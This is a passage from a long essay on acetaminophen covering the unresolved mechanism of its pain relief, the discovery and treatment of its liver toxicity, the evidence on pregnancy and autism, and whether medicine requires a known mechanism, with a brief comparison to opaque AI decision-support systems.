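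Earlier work in Vienna had also pointed to nerves outside the brain, but it implicated a different substance and channel. In *The paracetamol metabolite N-acetylp-benzoquinone imine reduces excitability*, Ray, Salzer and colleagues (2019) exposed rat neurons to NAPQI, the breakdown product that damages the liver in an overdose. NAPQI made the neurons less excitable by opening potassium channels called KV7. AM404 had no such effect, which is hard to reconcile with the Jerusalem result, since both groups used sensory neurons from rats.

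The Vienna group followed this up in live animals with inflamed tissue. In *Analgesic Action of Acetaminophen via Kv7 Channels* (2022), Stampf, Ciotu and colleagues found that a KV7 blocker weakened acetaminophen's pain relief when the blocker circulated through the whole body, but not when they injected it around the spinal cord. They also found no relevant amount of acetaminophen's breakdown products in the spinal fluid, but the products they report measuring come from the NAPQI route, so this is only weak evidence about whether the brain makes AM404.

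### Two opposite results from Indiana

In May 2025, two groups at Indiana University published nearly opposite conclusions from experiments on diacylglycerol lipase (DAGL), an enzyme that makes the endocannabinoid 2-AG. DAGL has an alpha and a beta form.

Dvorakova, Bosquez-Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Acetaminophen inhibits diacylglycerol lipase synthesis of 2-arachidonoyl glycerol*, found that acetaminophen itself, before the body converts it into anything else, inhibits DAGL-alpha but not DAGL-beta. Cells then make less of the endocannabinoid 2-AG. This was surprising because researchers normally expect more endocannabinoid to mean less pain, as Michaela Dvorakova told the Indiana broadcaster WFYI (2025). To check whether less 2-AG could relieve pain, her group gave mice a different DAGL inhibitor, RHC80267, and put them on a hot plate. Normal mice tolerated the heat for longer, but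 mice without the cannabinoid receptor CB1 didn't. This result shows that inhibiting DAGL can relieve one kind of pain, but it doesn't show that acetaminophen relieves pain this way, because the mice were given RHC80267 instead.

Jesus, Wirt and colleagues (2025), in *Acetaminophen attenuates pathological pain through a mechanism that requires CB1 cannabinoid receptors*, tested acetaminophen with DAGL inhibitors in mice that had either a paw inflamed by an injection or a small surgical cut in the paw. They pressed a plastic filament against the sole and recorded how much force made the mouse pull away. Acetaminophen let the mice bear more force, though the inflamed paws stayed just as swollen. When the mice received RHC80267 or another DAGL inhibitor beforehand, most or all of this benefit disappeared. Neither inhibitor relieved pain when given alone. Acetaminophen therefore seemed to need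 a working DAGL enzyme in these mice, whereas Dvorakova and colleagues think it relieves pain by inhibiting one.

The two results may concern different kinds of pain. A hot plate causes brief pain in a healthy animal, while an inflamed or cut paw is sore for days. The doses also differed from those in some earlier work, and a DAGL inhibitor can affect other enzymes. Jesus and colleagues cite studies in which DAGL inhibitors did relieve inflammatory or nerve pain, but the effect in those studies depended on DAGL-beta, the form that acetaminophen apparently does not affect. An earlier experiment by Mallet and colleagues supports neither group, because it found no change in 2-AG in mouse brains after acetaminophen.

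In the experiments by Jesus and colleagues, two drugs that enter the brain and block CB1, a cannabis receptor, reduced acetaminophen's pain relief, but a CB1 blocker that stays outside the brain did not. If acetaminophen worked mainly by blocking sodium channels in the nerves of the paw, as the Jerusalem group believes, blocking CB1 in the brain should have little effect. The drug may act in both places, and each experiment may have been set up to detect only one of them.

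A separate test on uninjured mice gives a reason to consider fever and pain separately. The highest dose, 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, lowered the animals' body temperature, and neither a CB1 blocker nor a DAGL inhibitor prevented this. The drug evidently lowered temperature by a different mechanism from the one that eased pain in the injured mice, although these mice had no fever and their temperature fell below normal. A 70-kilogram adult who takes one gram gets about 14 milligrams per kilogram. Small animals clear drugs faster and need larger doses, but a dose this large may still have effects that an ordinary tablet doesn't.

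### Forty patients in Florida

There is little human evidence on the endocannabinoid account. In *Endocannabinoids, perioperative pain, and acetaminophen in patients undergoing total knee arthroplasty*, Clendenen, Clendenen and colleagues (2026) studied 40 people having a knee replaced at the Mayo Clinic in Jacksonville, Florida. Each received a gram of intravenous acetaminophen before the operation. The team took blood just before the dose, an hour after it, and one to two days after surgery.

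Blood levels of PEA and SEA, two relatives of anandamide, rose after the drug. Levels of anandamide itself and 2-AG didn't rise significantly. The increases in PEA and SEA were barely significant (p = 0.047 and 0.04, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The team had compared eight such compounds, so one or both increases could easily be due to chance.

Even if the increase was real, acetaminophen might not have caused it. Every patient received the drug, and the researchers acknowledge that stress before the operation could have changed the levels. Most versions of the endocannabinoid account place the effect in the brain and spinal cord, but the researchers sampled the spinal fluid only once, after giving the drug, so they couldn't tell whether anything in it had changed. The study is compatible with the endocannabinoid account but does little to support it. Clendenen told his university's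 news service that the findings weren't enough to change clinical practice.

### What would decide between the accounts

More rodent experiments could settle some of the disagreements. For example, laboratories could test acetaminophen on hot-plate pain and on an inflamed paw in the same strain of mice, measuring 2-AG in the relevant nerves each time. But even clear results in mice might not apply to people. *20:4-NAPE induced changes of mechanical sensitivity and DRG neurons excitability*, a 2025 study of a related pathway, notes that drugs acting on anandamide looked promising in rodents but failed in clinical trials.

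The most informative experiments would use the method of the mouse studies in human volunteers, giving them acetaminophen, blocking one step in a proposed mechanism, and testing whether the drug still relieves pain. For each account, the table lists a result that would count heavily against it.

| Proposed route to pain relief | Main site | Result in people that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
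| Less prostaglandin | Brain and spinal cord | An ordinary dose relieves pain without lowering prostaglandins there |
| AM404 acting on TRPV1 and CB1 | Brain | Relief survives when FAAH is blocked |
| AM404 blocking NaV1.7 and NaV1.8 | Sensory nerves | Sensory nerves contain too little AM404 after an ordinary dose |
| Less 2-AG, through DAGL-alpha | Circuits with CB1 receptors | Relief occurs although 2-AG doesn't fall |
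| NAPQI opening KV7 channels | Sensory nerves | Relief survives when KV7 is blocked |
| Descending serotonin fibres | Brainstem to spinal cord | Relief survives when the serotonin receptors are blocked |

Some of these tests would be hard to run because researchers can't readily take nerve samples from healthy volunteers, and a drug that blocks CB1 throughout the brain can affect mood. If acetaminophen works by several routes at once, blocking one might reduce the relief only slightly, which would make the result hard to interpret.

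### What "mechanism unknown" means here

Nicolas and colleagues consider the AM404 account well supported, but say that nobody has reduced it to "a single, human-validated molecular target". Researchers know how the body breaks acetaminophen down, that it enters the brain, that it has little effect on inflammation, and roughly how it lowers a fever. Its mechanism is unknown in the sense that they have several partly supported explanations for how it relieves pain, but no agreement on which of them accounts for the relief.

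It is not obvious what would count as a full explanation of how a painkiller works. Aspirin is the usual example of one that pharmacologists now understand. It disables COX, so the injured tissue makes less prostaglandin and the nerve endings there become less sensitive. This explanation does not cover how prostaglandins sensitise a nerve, how the atoms of the drug and the enzyme fit together, or how signals in the brain become a feeling of pain. Nobody can answer the last of these questions for any painkiller. No drug would have a known mechanism if every further question had to be answered first.

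A more practical standard would require a known target in the human body, evidence that an ordinary dose delivers enough of the active substance to that target, and evidence that blocking the target removes the benefit. Acetaminophen comes reasonably close to meeting this standard for fever but falls short on all three requirements for pain, although rodent studies suggest several possible targets.

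Knowing the correct mechanism matters more for designing new drugs than for using acetaminophen. Alexander Binshtok and Avi Priel, who led the Jerusalem study, want to design more stable versions of AM404, and they could waste years if the sodium channels turn out to be the wrong target. A dentist who recommends acetaminophen after an extraction can rely on the surgical trials whichever account is correct.

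Acetaminophen is only partly a black box today, though. It was much closer to a complete one in 1955, when the paediatricians who prescribed Tylenol Elixir had no good account of how it lowered a fever or eased pain. Flower and Vane's proposal was still more than fifteen years away.

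## What harms did acetaminophen turn out to have, and what revealed them?

Acetaminophen had been on sale in Britain for ten years before doctors reported that an overdose could destroy the liver. *Acute Liver Necrosis Following Overdose of Paracetamol* (Davidson and Eastham, 1966) described two patients at the Royal Infirmary in Edinburgh, a woman of 30 and a man of 28, who had each taken a large overdose. The man seemed physically well for the first day, but both patients died within four days. Microscopic examination showed dead liver cells around the small central veins.

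The cause wasn't obvious, because both patients had also been taking psychiatric drugs and sedatives, and a virus can destroy a liver too. But viral hepatitis usually begins with fever and takes about three weeks to kill. Acetaminophen was the only drug both patients had taken in more than the usual amount, and the levels in their blood were about nine and ten times the highest that other researchers had measured after a one-gram dose. Another team had just reported that acetaminophen could kill liver cells in rats. Davidson and Eastham concluded that acetaminophen, perhaps aided by one of the psychiatric drugs, had poisoned the liver directly, but they couldn't say how. By the end of the 1960s, doctors had published details of only 15 acetaminophen overdoses.

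Trials of the drug's effect on pain and fever could not have revealed this danger, however many people they enrolled. They use normal doses, such as one gram, which a healthy liver disposes of safely. The danger starts at higher doses, and researchers could not ethically give volunteers an overdose.

### How a safe drug becomes a poison

The liver conjugates most acetaminophen, meaning it attaches either sulfate or a relative of sugar called glucuronide, to form harmless compounds that leave in the urine. Kurt, Ugan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of the Effects of Artemisinin on Acetaminophen-Induced Acute Liver Toxicity*, put the conjugated share of a normal dose at about 90%. Another 2% leaves the body unchanged. Liver enzymes of the cytochrome P450 family turn the remaining 8% or so into NAPQI, a highly reactive compound, though other estimates of this share range from 5% to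 10%. Glutathione, a protective molecule that liver cells make, binds to NAPQI and makes it harmless.

An overdose overwhelms both defences. The conjugating enzymes reach their limit, so a larger share of the drug becomes NAPQI, which uses up glutathione faster than the liver can replace it. According to Monroe and El Jabbour (2024) in *Educational Case*, the leftover NAPQI attaches to proteins in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. The damaged mitochondria leak electrons, which produce reactive oxygen compounds, and these damage the cell's membranes and DNA until it dies. The enzymes that make NAPQI are most plentiful around the central veins, where Davidson and Eastham saw the dead cells.

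A rough calculation shows why the danger rises faster than the dose. The usual maximum for an adult is 4 g a day. The table compares that with 15 g, first assuming that the shares stay the same, then assuming that the liver can conjugate no more than 12 g.

| Fate of the drug | 4 g | 15 g, same shares | 15 g, conjugation limited to 12 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugated | 3.6 g | 13.5 g | 12.0 g |
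| Leaves unchanged | 0.08 g | 0.3 g | 0.3 g |
| Becomes NAPQI | 0.32 g | 1.2 g | 2.7 g |

If the share of the drug that turns into NAPQI stays constant, 15 g produces 3.75 times as much NAPQI as 4 g, in line with the dose. If conjugation is limited to 12 g, 15 g produces more than eight times as much. Conjugation falls short by only a ninth, but the leftover 1.5 g more than doubles the small amount that was already turning into NAPQI. The 12 g limit is invented to keep the sum simple. Real livers differ and process the drug over many hours, so there is no sharp cut-off. Timing also matters, because spreading 4 g over a day gives the liver time to make more glutathione.

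### The antidote

Researchers worked out this pathway in the early 1970s, largely in mice, and published the main papers in 1973. Their findings suggested that when the liver runs out of glutathione, patients could be treated by giving it the material to make more. Mitchell and colleagues made the case for this treatment in a 1974 paper. *The 100 most influential publications in paracetamol poisoning treatment* (Zyoud, Waring and colleagues, 2016) ranks that paper among the most cited in the field. N-acetylcysteine enters cells easily and supplies cysteine, the scarcest of the three amino acids in glutathione.

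Doctors couldn't choose N-acetylcysteine from the theory alone, because several related compounds might have worked too. A group in Edinburgh, led by the pharmacologist Laurie Prescott, had already tried cysteamine and methionine. In 1977 they reported on their first 15 patients in *Treatment of paracetamol (acetaminophen) poisoning with N-acetylcysteine*. Twelve received the antidote within ten hours of the overdose, and 11 of them had normal or only slightly disturbed liver tests. The other developed severe liver damage, as did all three patients who started treatment later. Patients tolerated N-acetylcysteine much better than cysteamine.

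Two years later, *Intravenous N-acetylcysteine* (1979) reported a larger comparison from the Edinburgh group. Severe liver damage developed in one of 62 patients who received the antidote within ten hours, against 33 of 57 earlier patients who had received only supportive care. Patients weren't randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to think of a difference in patients or nursing that would cut severe damage from 58% to 2%. Nobody has run a placebo-controlled trial of early treatment, and after these results few doctors would have agreed to withhold the antidote.

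Experience with patients also corrected the early advice about how late treatment could start. The Edinburgh group had found treatment "completely ineffective" after 15 hours. *Efficacy of oral N-acetylcysteine in the treatment of acetaminophen overdose* (1988), an American study of 2,540 patients, found that among those at probable risk, liver damage developed in 6.1% of those who started treatment within ten hours and 26.4% of those who started between ten and 24 hours. Even high-risk patients who started after 16 hours did better than past untreated patients, so the researchers recommended treatment up to at least 24 hours. Keays, Harrison and colleagues later ran a controlled trial, *Intravenous acetylcysteine in paracetamol induced fulminant hepatic failure* (1991), but its patients already had liver failure, so it couldn't measure how well early treatment prevents it.

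Doctors would have had little reason to try a source of cysteine as an antidote if they hadn't known about glutathione's role in the mechanism, but they accepted it because of clinical results. The mouse experiments couldn't show that treatment protects almost everyone if given within eight hours of the overdose, or that it is still worth giving a day later. The best antidote dose for a very large overdose is still uncertain because nobody compared doses systematically.

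### Who needs treatment

Many patients feel well, or only slightly sick, during the first day after an overdose, when the antidote works best. Doctors can't wait for symptoms, so they measure acetaminophen in the blood and use a graph called the Rumack-Matthew nomogram to decide whom to treat. The treatment line on the American version starts at 150 micrograms per millilitre four hours after the overdose and halves every four hours. A reading of 80 is therefore well below the line at four hours but more than twice its value at 12 hours. The graph doesn't work if the patient took the tablets over several hours or can't say when they took them.

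The nomogram depends less on the toxic pathway than the antidote does. By 1971, before the main papers on the mechanism, doctors in Edinburgh had established the link between the amount of drug and the risk of liver damage, and the nomogram was based on their patients' blood levels and outcomes. A high level long after an overdose is a bad sign because the liver is clearing the drug slowly and has had longer to run out of glutathione. The pathway explains this, but not exactly where to draw the treatment line. Britain first set the line at 200 mg/L at four hours, then lowered it to 100 mg/L for everyone in 2012, which sent more people to hospital for treatment at considerable cost.

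The number of tablets taken in an overdose is a poor guide to liver damage. In *Outcomes of patients with acetaminophen-associated toxic hepatitis*, Hou, Lin and colleagues (2013) examined the records of 187 people in Taiwan who had taken overdoses, 15 of whom developed severe liver inflammation. Those 15 hadn't taken significantly more than the others, but they had reached hospital after about 16 hours on average, compared with about five. With so few cases, the researchers couldn't confirm any single risk factor in their statistical model.

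The pathway suggests who should be more vulnerable. Fasting and malnutrition reduce glutathione, while long-term heavy drinking and some drugs for epilepsy or tuberculosis increase the enzymes that make NAPQI. A single bout of drinking has the opposite effect because alcohol temporarily inhibits the main enzyme. These predictions are reasonable but have been less useful in treating patients than one might expect. Zyoud and colleagues say that neither a history of drinking nor tests for malnutrition are reliable enough for routine decisions. British doctors applied the 100 line only to "high risk" patients until the 2012 change removed that distinction. *Are some people at increased risk of paracetamol-induced liver injury?*, a critical review, notes that experts still disagree about whether normal doses ever cause liver poisoning.

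### Deaths and the limit on tablet strength

Acetaminophen overdose kills about 300 people a year in the United States, or roughly 0.4% of those who overdose, according to *Multiorgan Failure Secondary to Intentional Acetaminophen Overdose-Induced Methemoglobinemia*. That is a small number for such a widely used drug, but acetaminophen caused almost half of US cases of acute liver failure in adults between 1998 and 2013, according to a national study cited in *Mechanisms of acetaminophen hepatotoxicity and their translation to the human pathophysiology*. It also accounts for about a fifth of liver transplant cases, according to *Idiosyncratic Drug Reaction*. In Britain, overdoses bring 82,000 to 90,000 people to hospital each year.

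More than half of the American liver-failure cases follow accidental overdoses, often taken over several days of pain or fever. Many of these patients take a product that combines acetaminophen with an opioid or a sleep aid. Someone in severe pain may take extra tablets for the opioid without realising how much acetaminophen they contain.

*Population prevalence of high dose paracetamol in dispensed paracetamol/opioid prescription combinations* reports that in 2009 FDA advisers recommended ending prescription acetaminophen combinations. They also wanted to lower the maximum daily dose to 3.25 g. In January 2011 the FDA chose a milder measure, limiting prescription combinations to 325 mg of acetaminophen per tablet or other dosage unit. Earlier tablets had contained 500, 650 or 750 mg. Taking eight of the strongest tablets in a day meant taking 6 g of acetaminophen, compared with 2.6 g from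 eight of the new ones.

*Association of FDA Mandate Limiting Acetaminophen (Paracetamol) in Prescription Combination Opioid Products* (Orandi, McLeod and colleagues, 2023) compared trends before and after the FDA announced the limit. Its database covered 474 million hospital stays from 2007 to 2019, including 39,606 with both acetaminophen and opioid poisoning. The odds that a stay involved this combination were rising by 11% a year before the announcement. Afterwards they fell by 11% a year, and the rate dropped from 12.2 to 4.4 per 100,000 stays. In a separate group of 32 medical centres, the share of acute liver failure cases that involved the combination fell from 27.4% to 5.3%.

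The limit probably helped, but the study can't show how much. Manufacturers had until March 2014 to comply, but the researchers dated the change from the 2011 announcement, so some of the early decline may have had other causes. Labels also carried stronger warnings, and doctors may have changed how they prescribed opioids. NIDDK, the US government institute for digestive and kidney diseases, called for more research to separate these explanations. Evidence from Canada supports the limit's role, because hospital admissions there did not decline after new labels were introduced without a limit on strength, according to SciTechDaily.

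Regulators could have set this limit without knowing about NAPQI, because blood levels and case histories had already shown that the injury depends on the dose.

### Long-term use

The evidence is much less clear for people who take normal doses for months or years. Nicolas and colleagues list heart, kidney and gut problems among the risks of long-term use. Roberts and colleagues had earlier reviewed cohort studies, which follow people over time without assigning their treatment, and found that these problems generally became more common as the dose rose.

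The higher risk at higher doses may not mean that acetaminophen caused the harm, although such a pattern often suggests that a drug is the cause. Doctors advise patients with weak hearts, damaged kidneys or a history of ulcers to take acetaminophen instead of ibuprofen. These patients are more likely to have further health problems whichever drug they take, and the sickest may also have the most pain and take the most tablets. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that researchers have recorded.

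Uncertainty about how acetaminophen relieves pain makes it harder to tell whether the drug causes these harms. Ibuprofen and similar drugs damage the stomach and kidneys by blocking COX enzymes outside the brain. If acetaminophen also blocks these enzymes at high daily doses, it could plausibly cause similar damage. If it acts almost entirely in the brain or through its metabolite AM404, the associations would more likely reflect who takes the drug. Long randomised trials that counted heart attacks, kidney failure and bleeding could answer the question even if the mechanism remained uncertain.

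### Pregnancy and autism

In September 2025, President Donald Trump advised pregnant women not to take acetaminophen, citing a risk of autism. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, had promised in April to identify the cause of autism by September, according to Techdirt's *Trump Admin Tells Expecting Mothers To Avoid Tylenol Due To Unproven Link* (2025). The FDA also moved to add a warning to the drug's label about possible risks in pregnancy.

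The concern had some basis in several studies, which had found slightly more autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) among children whose mothers used acetaminophen while pregnant. But the infection, fever or chronic pain that led women to take the drug might itself affect the child. Parents also pass on genes that influence both their own health and their children's development.

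Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing siblings whose mother took acetaminophen in one pregnancy but not in another. Ahlqvist and colleagues did this in 2024 with Swedish records of 2,480,797 children born between 1995 and 2019, about 186,000 of whom had been exposed. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a narrative review, rates their study as the best evidence available. In the ordinary comparison, 1.42% of exposed children had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of the others. The difference disappeared among siblings, where the hazard ratio for autism, which would be 1 if exposure made no difference, was just under 1 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to about 1.05). The researchers also found no association with ADHD or intellectual disability.

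Even the top of that interval would mean only about seven extra diagnoses per 10,000 children. This calculation assumes that the records correctly show who took the drug, but they probably missed many users. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Uncertain Evidence, Certain Consequences* notes that the Swedish records show use in about 7.5% of pregnancies, while other studies find about 50%. If many "unexposed" children were exposed, any effect of the drug would look smaller than it is. Comparing siblings could also hide a real effect if the drug acts through biological changes that run in families. These limitations are serious, but they are not evidence that acetaminophen causes autism.

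Later reviews mostly support the Swedish result. *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment* (D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues, 2026), a review published in a *Lancet* journal in January, included 43 studies, pooled 17 of them, and found no association with autism, ADHD or intellectual disability. *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reported that another sibling study reached a similar conclusion that summer. *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* (Dolan, 2026) described an October review in which the associations shrank when researchers concentrated on the best studies, although small ones remained in some analyses.

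One recent exception is *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* (Oliveira, Lemos and colleagues, 2026), which pooled observational studies and found 18% higher odds of autism after exposure. In *Comments on*, a letter to the same journal, Amorim, Delgado and colleagues (2026) attributed the increase to one number that the reviewers had miscopied from a study. The US Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine still recommends acetaminophen as the first choice for pain and fever in pregnancy. That advice seems right on the present evidence, which makes a large effect very unlikely but can't exclude a tiny one.

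Knowledge of mechanisms has done little to settle this dispute. Scientists have suggested that acetaminophen might harm a developing brain through oxidative stress or by disturbing hormones, but that doesn't show that it does so at the doses pregnant women take. The lack of a convincing mechanism wouldn't prove the drug safe either, since doctors recognised the liver damage years before anyone could explain it. A good mechanism could still help researchers decide which weeks of pregnancy to study and what to measure in the mother's blood. Liver poisoning was much easier to investigate because it follows a known overdose within days and leaves visible damage, whereas autism appears years after birth and has many influences, most of them unrelated to any medicine.

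### What the liver research means for the precedent

Scientists understand in detail how an acetaminophen overdose, the drug's most serious danger, poisons the body, and doctors use this knowledge whenever they treat one. Defenders of opaque AI who cite the drug rarely mention this. Trials can show that acetaminophen works without explaining how, but they don't cover the doses that cause poisoning. Understanding the poisoning led to a treatment that has saved many lives. A hospital that buys an opaque decision-support system because it did well in a trial may have no comparable understanding of how the system fails.

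## Does medicine require a known mechanism before it accepts a treatment?

A company can get a drug approved in the United States without knowing how it works, but not without showing that it is safe and effective for a stated use. Regulators do rely on knowledge of mechanisms for many smaller decisions, most of all when nobody can run a good trial.

### What American drug law asks for

Under the 1938 law that applied when Tylenol Elixir went on sale, a company sent the FDA evidence of safety and could start selling after 60 days if it heard nothing back. That evidence was often poor. *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, Junod's history of the agency's standards, quotes former FDA chief counsel William Goodrich, who recalled that companies gave samples to local doctors and received letters such as "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." One expert estimated in 1951 that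 45% of clinical trials had no control group.

Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on the drug industry from the late 1950s, but his bill made little progress until 1962, when Americans learned about thalidomide. This sedative, sold in more than 40 countries, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann explains that she found the company's evidence closer to testimonials than to clinical research. After reading that thalidomide could damage nerves, she also asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. She asked because she had studied how drugs cross the placenta, although nobody yet knew how thalidomide harms a fetus.

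The 1962 amendments require "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug has the effect its maker claims. The standard of proof is fairly modest. Junod points out that Congress could have chosen the stricter "preponderance of evidence," and that a new drug doesn't have to be better than existing ones. The requirements are stricter about what kind of study counts. In 1970 the FDA issued rules that excluded uncontrolled studies as evidence of effectiveness, and a company defending an older drug needed positive results from at least two trials. The Philadelphia study of Tylenol Elixir would not have qualified, because every child in it took the drug.

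None of these rules requires a known mechanism. In *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016), the FDA tells manufacturers to summarise in the label what researchers have established about how a drug works and to leave out speculation. If the mechanism is unknown, manufacturers must state that in the label.

According to the FDA label for injectable acetaminophen, the precise mechanism by which the drug relieves pain and fever "is not established but is thought to primarily involve central actions", meaning actions in the brain and spinal cord. Many pharmacologists would be less cautious about how it reduces fever. The label is official confirmation that a regulator can approve a drug whose mechanism is uncertain.

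### Why evidence-based medicine distrusts theory

Many doctors hold a similar view about treatment decisions. In 1992 a group led by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada set out the principles of evidence-based medicine in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They argued that intuition, unsystematic experience and "pathophysiologic rationale", meaning reasoning from how a disease and its treatment work, aren't sufficient grounds for a decision. Supporters later ranked the types of evidence. For questions about treatment, the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 table puts systematic reviews of randomised trials at the top and reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom, below reports on a series of patients.

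Doctors had good reasons for this distrust. Radical mastectomy, which London also cites, became the standard operation for breast cancer after the American surgeon William Halsted promoted it in the 1890s. Halsted thought the cancer spread from the tumour through nearby tissue and lymph nodes, so he removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the nodes in the armpit. Bernard Fisher suspected that cancer cells often entered the bloodstream early, in which case cutting away more of the chest wouldn't help. In 1971 he and his colleagues began a trial that enrolled more than 1,600 women. After 25 years, women who had the radical operation had lived no longer than those who had less extensive surgery.

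In the 1980s and 1990s, oncologists reasoned that if higher doses of chemotherapy kill more cancer cells, a very high dose might control advanced breast cancer. That dose also destroys the bone marrow, so they collected some of the patient's marrow or blood stem cells beforehand and returned them afterwards. Tens of thousands of women had this gruelling treatment, many before results from randomised trials were available. Stadtmauer and colleagues published one of the main trials in 2000, with 199 women whose cancer had spread. After three years, 32% of the women who received the high dose were alive, compared with 38% of those who received ordinary chemotherapy. Chance could explain that difference, but there was no sign of the expected benefit.

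Beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots and other vegetables, seemed likely to prevent lung cancer because it can neutralise molecules that damage DNA, and studies of diet had found less lung cancer among people who ate more of it. The CARET trial gave beta-carotene and vitamin A, or a placebo, to 18,314 people at high risk, mostly smokers and former smokers, along with workers exposed to asbestos. The researchers stopped the trial 21 months early, in January 1996, because the supplement group had 28% more lung cancers and 17% more deaths. A plausible mechanism and observational evidence had both led to the wrong conclusion.

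According to the FDA's *Drug Therapeutics & Regulation in the U.S.*, triparanol was the first drug designed to block the body's production of cholesterol, and the agency approved it in 1960. Blocking production partway caused an intermediate substance to build up, and doctors began to report cataracts and hair loss. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 1962, and a whistleblower revealed that the company had falsified laboratory results. Large trials later showed that statins, which block an earlier step in the same process, prevent heart attacks. The idea of blocking cholesterol production was therefore sound, but the theory did not show which step was safe to block.

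The failure rate in drug development supports the same conclusion as these cases. London's figure of about nine failures in ten is still roughly right. BIO, an American biotechnology trade group, estimated from 2011 to 2020 data that 7.9% of drugs entering human trials eventually win approval. The hardest stage is phase II, where researchers usually first test whether a drug works in patients, and only 29% of drugs get past it. Nearly all the drugs tested had a plausible mechanism and encouraging laboratory results. However, some drugs fail for commercial reasons, and some mechanistic evidence is much better than the rest. Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics links its target to the disease.

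Doctors have also used a treatment successfully while believing the wrong theory about how it worked. The English physician William Withering studied foxglove in more than 150 cases of dropsy, a build-up of fluid in the body, and published his results in 1785. He noticed that the plant affected the heart, but attributed its benefits mainly to increased urination. Later researchers found that the effect on the heart mattered more. Withering's patients benefited anyway, and his notes on dosage were useful to doctors who did not know the true mechanism.

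### The case for requiring both kinds of evidence

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine requires evidence that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and evidence that a mechanism connects them. On this view, now called the Russo-Williamson thesis, trials and statistics are not enough on their own, because a correlation might be due to chance, bias or some third factor. Evidence of correlation is still needed because a mechanism might be too weak to matter, or another process in the body might cancel it out.

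This doesn't rule out acetaminophen, because we can have evidence that a mechanism exists without knowing its details. Suppose a switch in the hall turns on a light in the attic every time someone presses it. After fifty presses, you can be confident that something connects them even if you don't know where the wires run. Williamson and other defenders of the thesis accept that a set of large, careful trials can supply this kind of evidence about a drug. If the trials rule out chance and bias, the remaining explanation is that the drug does something in the body that produces the benefit.

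Acetaminophen passes this test for pain after surgery. Chance or biased selection can't plausibly explain the gap between drug and placebo in the 51 trials that Toms and colleagues pooled. The experiments on mice bred without certain genes are further evidence that a mechanism exists. Doctors can accept this evidence without deciding between AM404, sodium channels and the other proposed explanations. Acetaminophen fails the test for acute back pain because patients who took it in the PACE trial recovered no sooner than those who didn't.

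A stricter version of the thesis would require doctors to know the details of the mechanism. They would then have to say that nobody has established that acetaminophen relieves pain after surgery, which is implausible after 51 trials. The history of hand-washing also counts against the stricter version. In Vienna in 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime before examining women in labour, and the death rate in his maternity clinic fell from about 18% in April to around 2% that summer. Many colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because he couldn't explain convincingly how doctors' hands spread the disease, and women died as a result.

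The weaker version has the opposite problem, because if a good trial can supply both kinds of evidence, it isn't clear what requiring a mechanism adds. Part of the answer is that people judge trial results against what they already know about how the world works. In 2001 the Israeli doctor Leonard Leibovici reported a randomised trial in the *BMJ*'s Christmas issue, which is known for playful research. He randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections into two groups and had someone pray for one of them, four to ten years after the patients had been in hospital. Their fevers and hospital stays had been shorter than the other group's, and both differences were statistically significant. Almost everyone would put this down to chance, because no known process could let a prayer shorten a fever that ended years earlier. The same results would have been much more convincing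 if the treatment had been an antibiotic given during the infection.

### Howick's conditions

The philosopher Jeremy Howick, who helped write the Oxford table, is more sceptical of mechanisms than Russo and Williamson but doesn't dismiss them. In a 2011 article he offered a "qualified defense" of mechanistic reasoning, which means using knowledge of the steps between treatment and outcome to infer that the treatment will help. He argued that it usually fails because researchers don't know all the steps or overlook other effects of the treatment.

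One of the best-known failures involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppress the extra beats, such as flecainide, to save lives. In a trial that Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but could also trigger fatal heart rhythms. Doctors had relied on a mechanism to connect a surrogate endpoint, the extra beats, to survival.

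Howick would accept mechanistic reasoning as evidence if researchers understand every step from treatment to effect well enough and have accounted for the treatment's other effects. None of the explanations for acetaminophen's pain relief meets that standard. The case for N-acetylcysteine as an antidote to acetaminophen overdose came much closer, but researchers still needed results from patients to learn how late doctors could usefully give it. Howick's conditions are sensible, but they leave room for argument because researchers often can't tell that a step is missing until a trial goes wrong.

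### How regulators use mechanisms

In *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (2018), Aronson and colleagues, including Williamson, acknowledge that drug approval is a difficult case for people who value mechanistic evidence, because regulators almost always have randomised trials. But they argue that mechanistic evidence contributes to nearly every stage of approval, including choosing the dose, assessing harms and extending a licence to new groups of patients. The FDA label for injectable acetaminophen has examples of this, even though the drug's mechanism of action is uncertain.

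Developers can use a drug's concentration in the blood to set a dose for each age without running a large trial of every possible dose. For example, newborns delivered after more than 32 weeks of pregnancy reach about the same blood concentration of acetaminophen on 12.5 mg per kilogram of body weight as older children do on 15 mg per kilogram, or adults on a standard 1-gram dose. This approach assumes that a given concentration has much the same effect at every age.

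The FDA made a similar assumption when it accepted the injection for pain in children aged two and over, relying on controlled trials in adults and on safety data and blood levels from children. But in a trial of 198 children under two, all of whom received an opioid, those who also received acetaminophen needed as much extra opioid as those who received a placebo. The opioid may have left little pain for acetaminophen to relieve, or acetaminophen may work less well in a very young nervous system. A settled account of how it relieves pain would help researchers choose between these explanations. For fever, the FDA accepted the injection even for premature babies born at 32 weeks or later.

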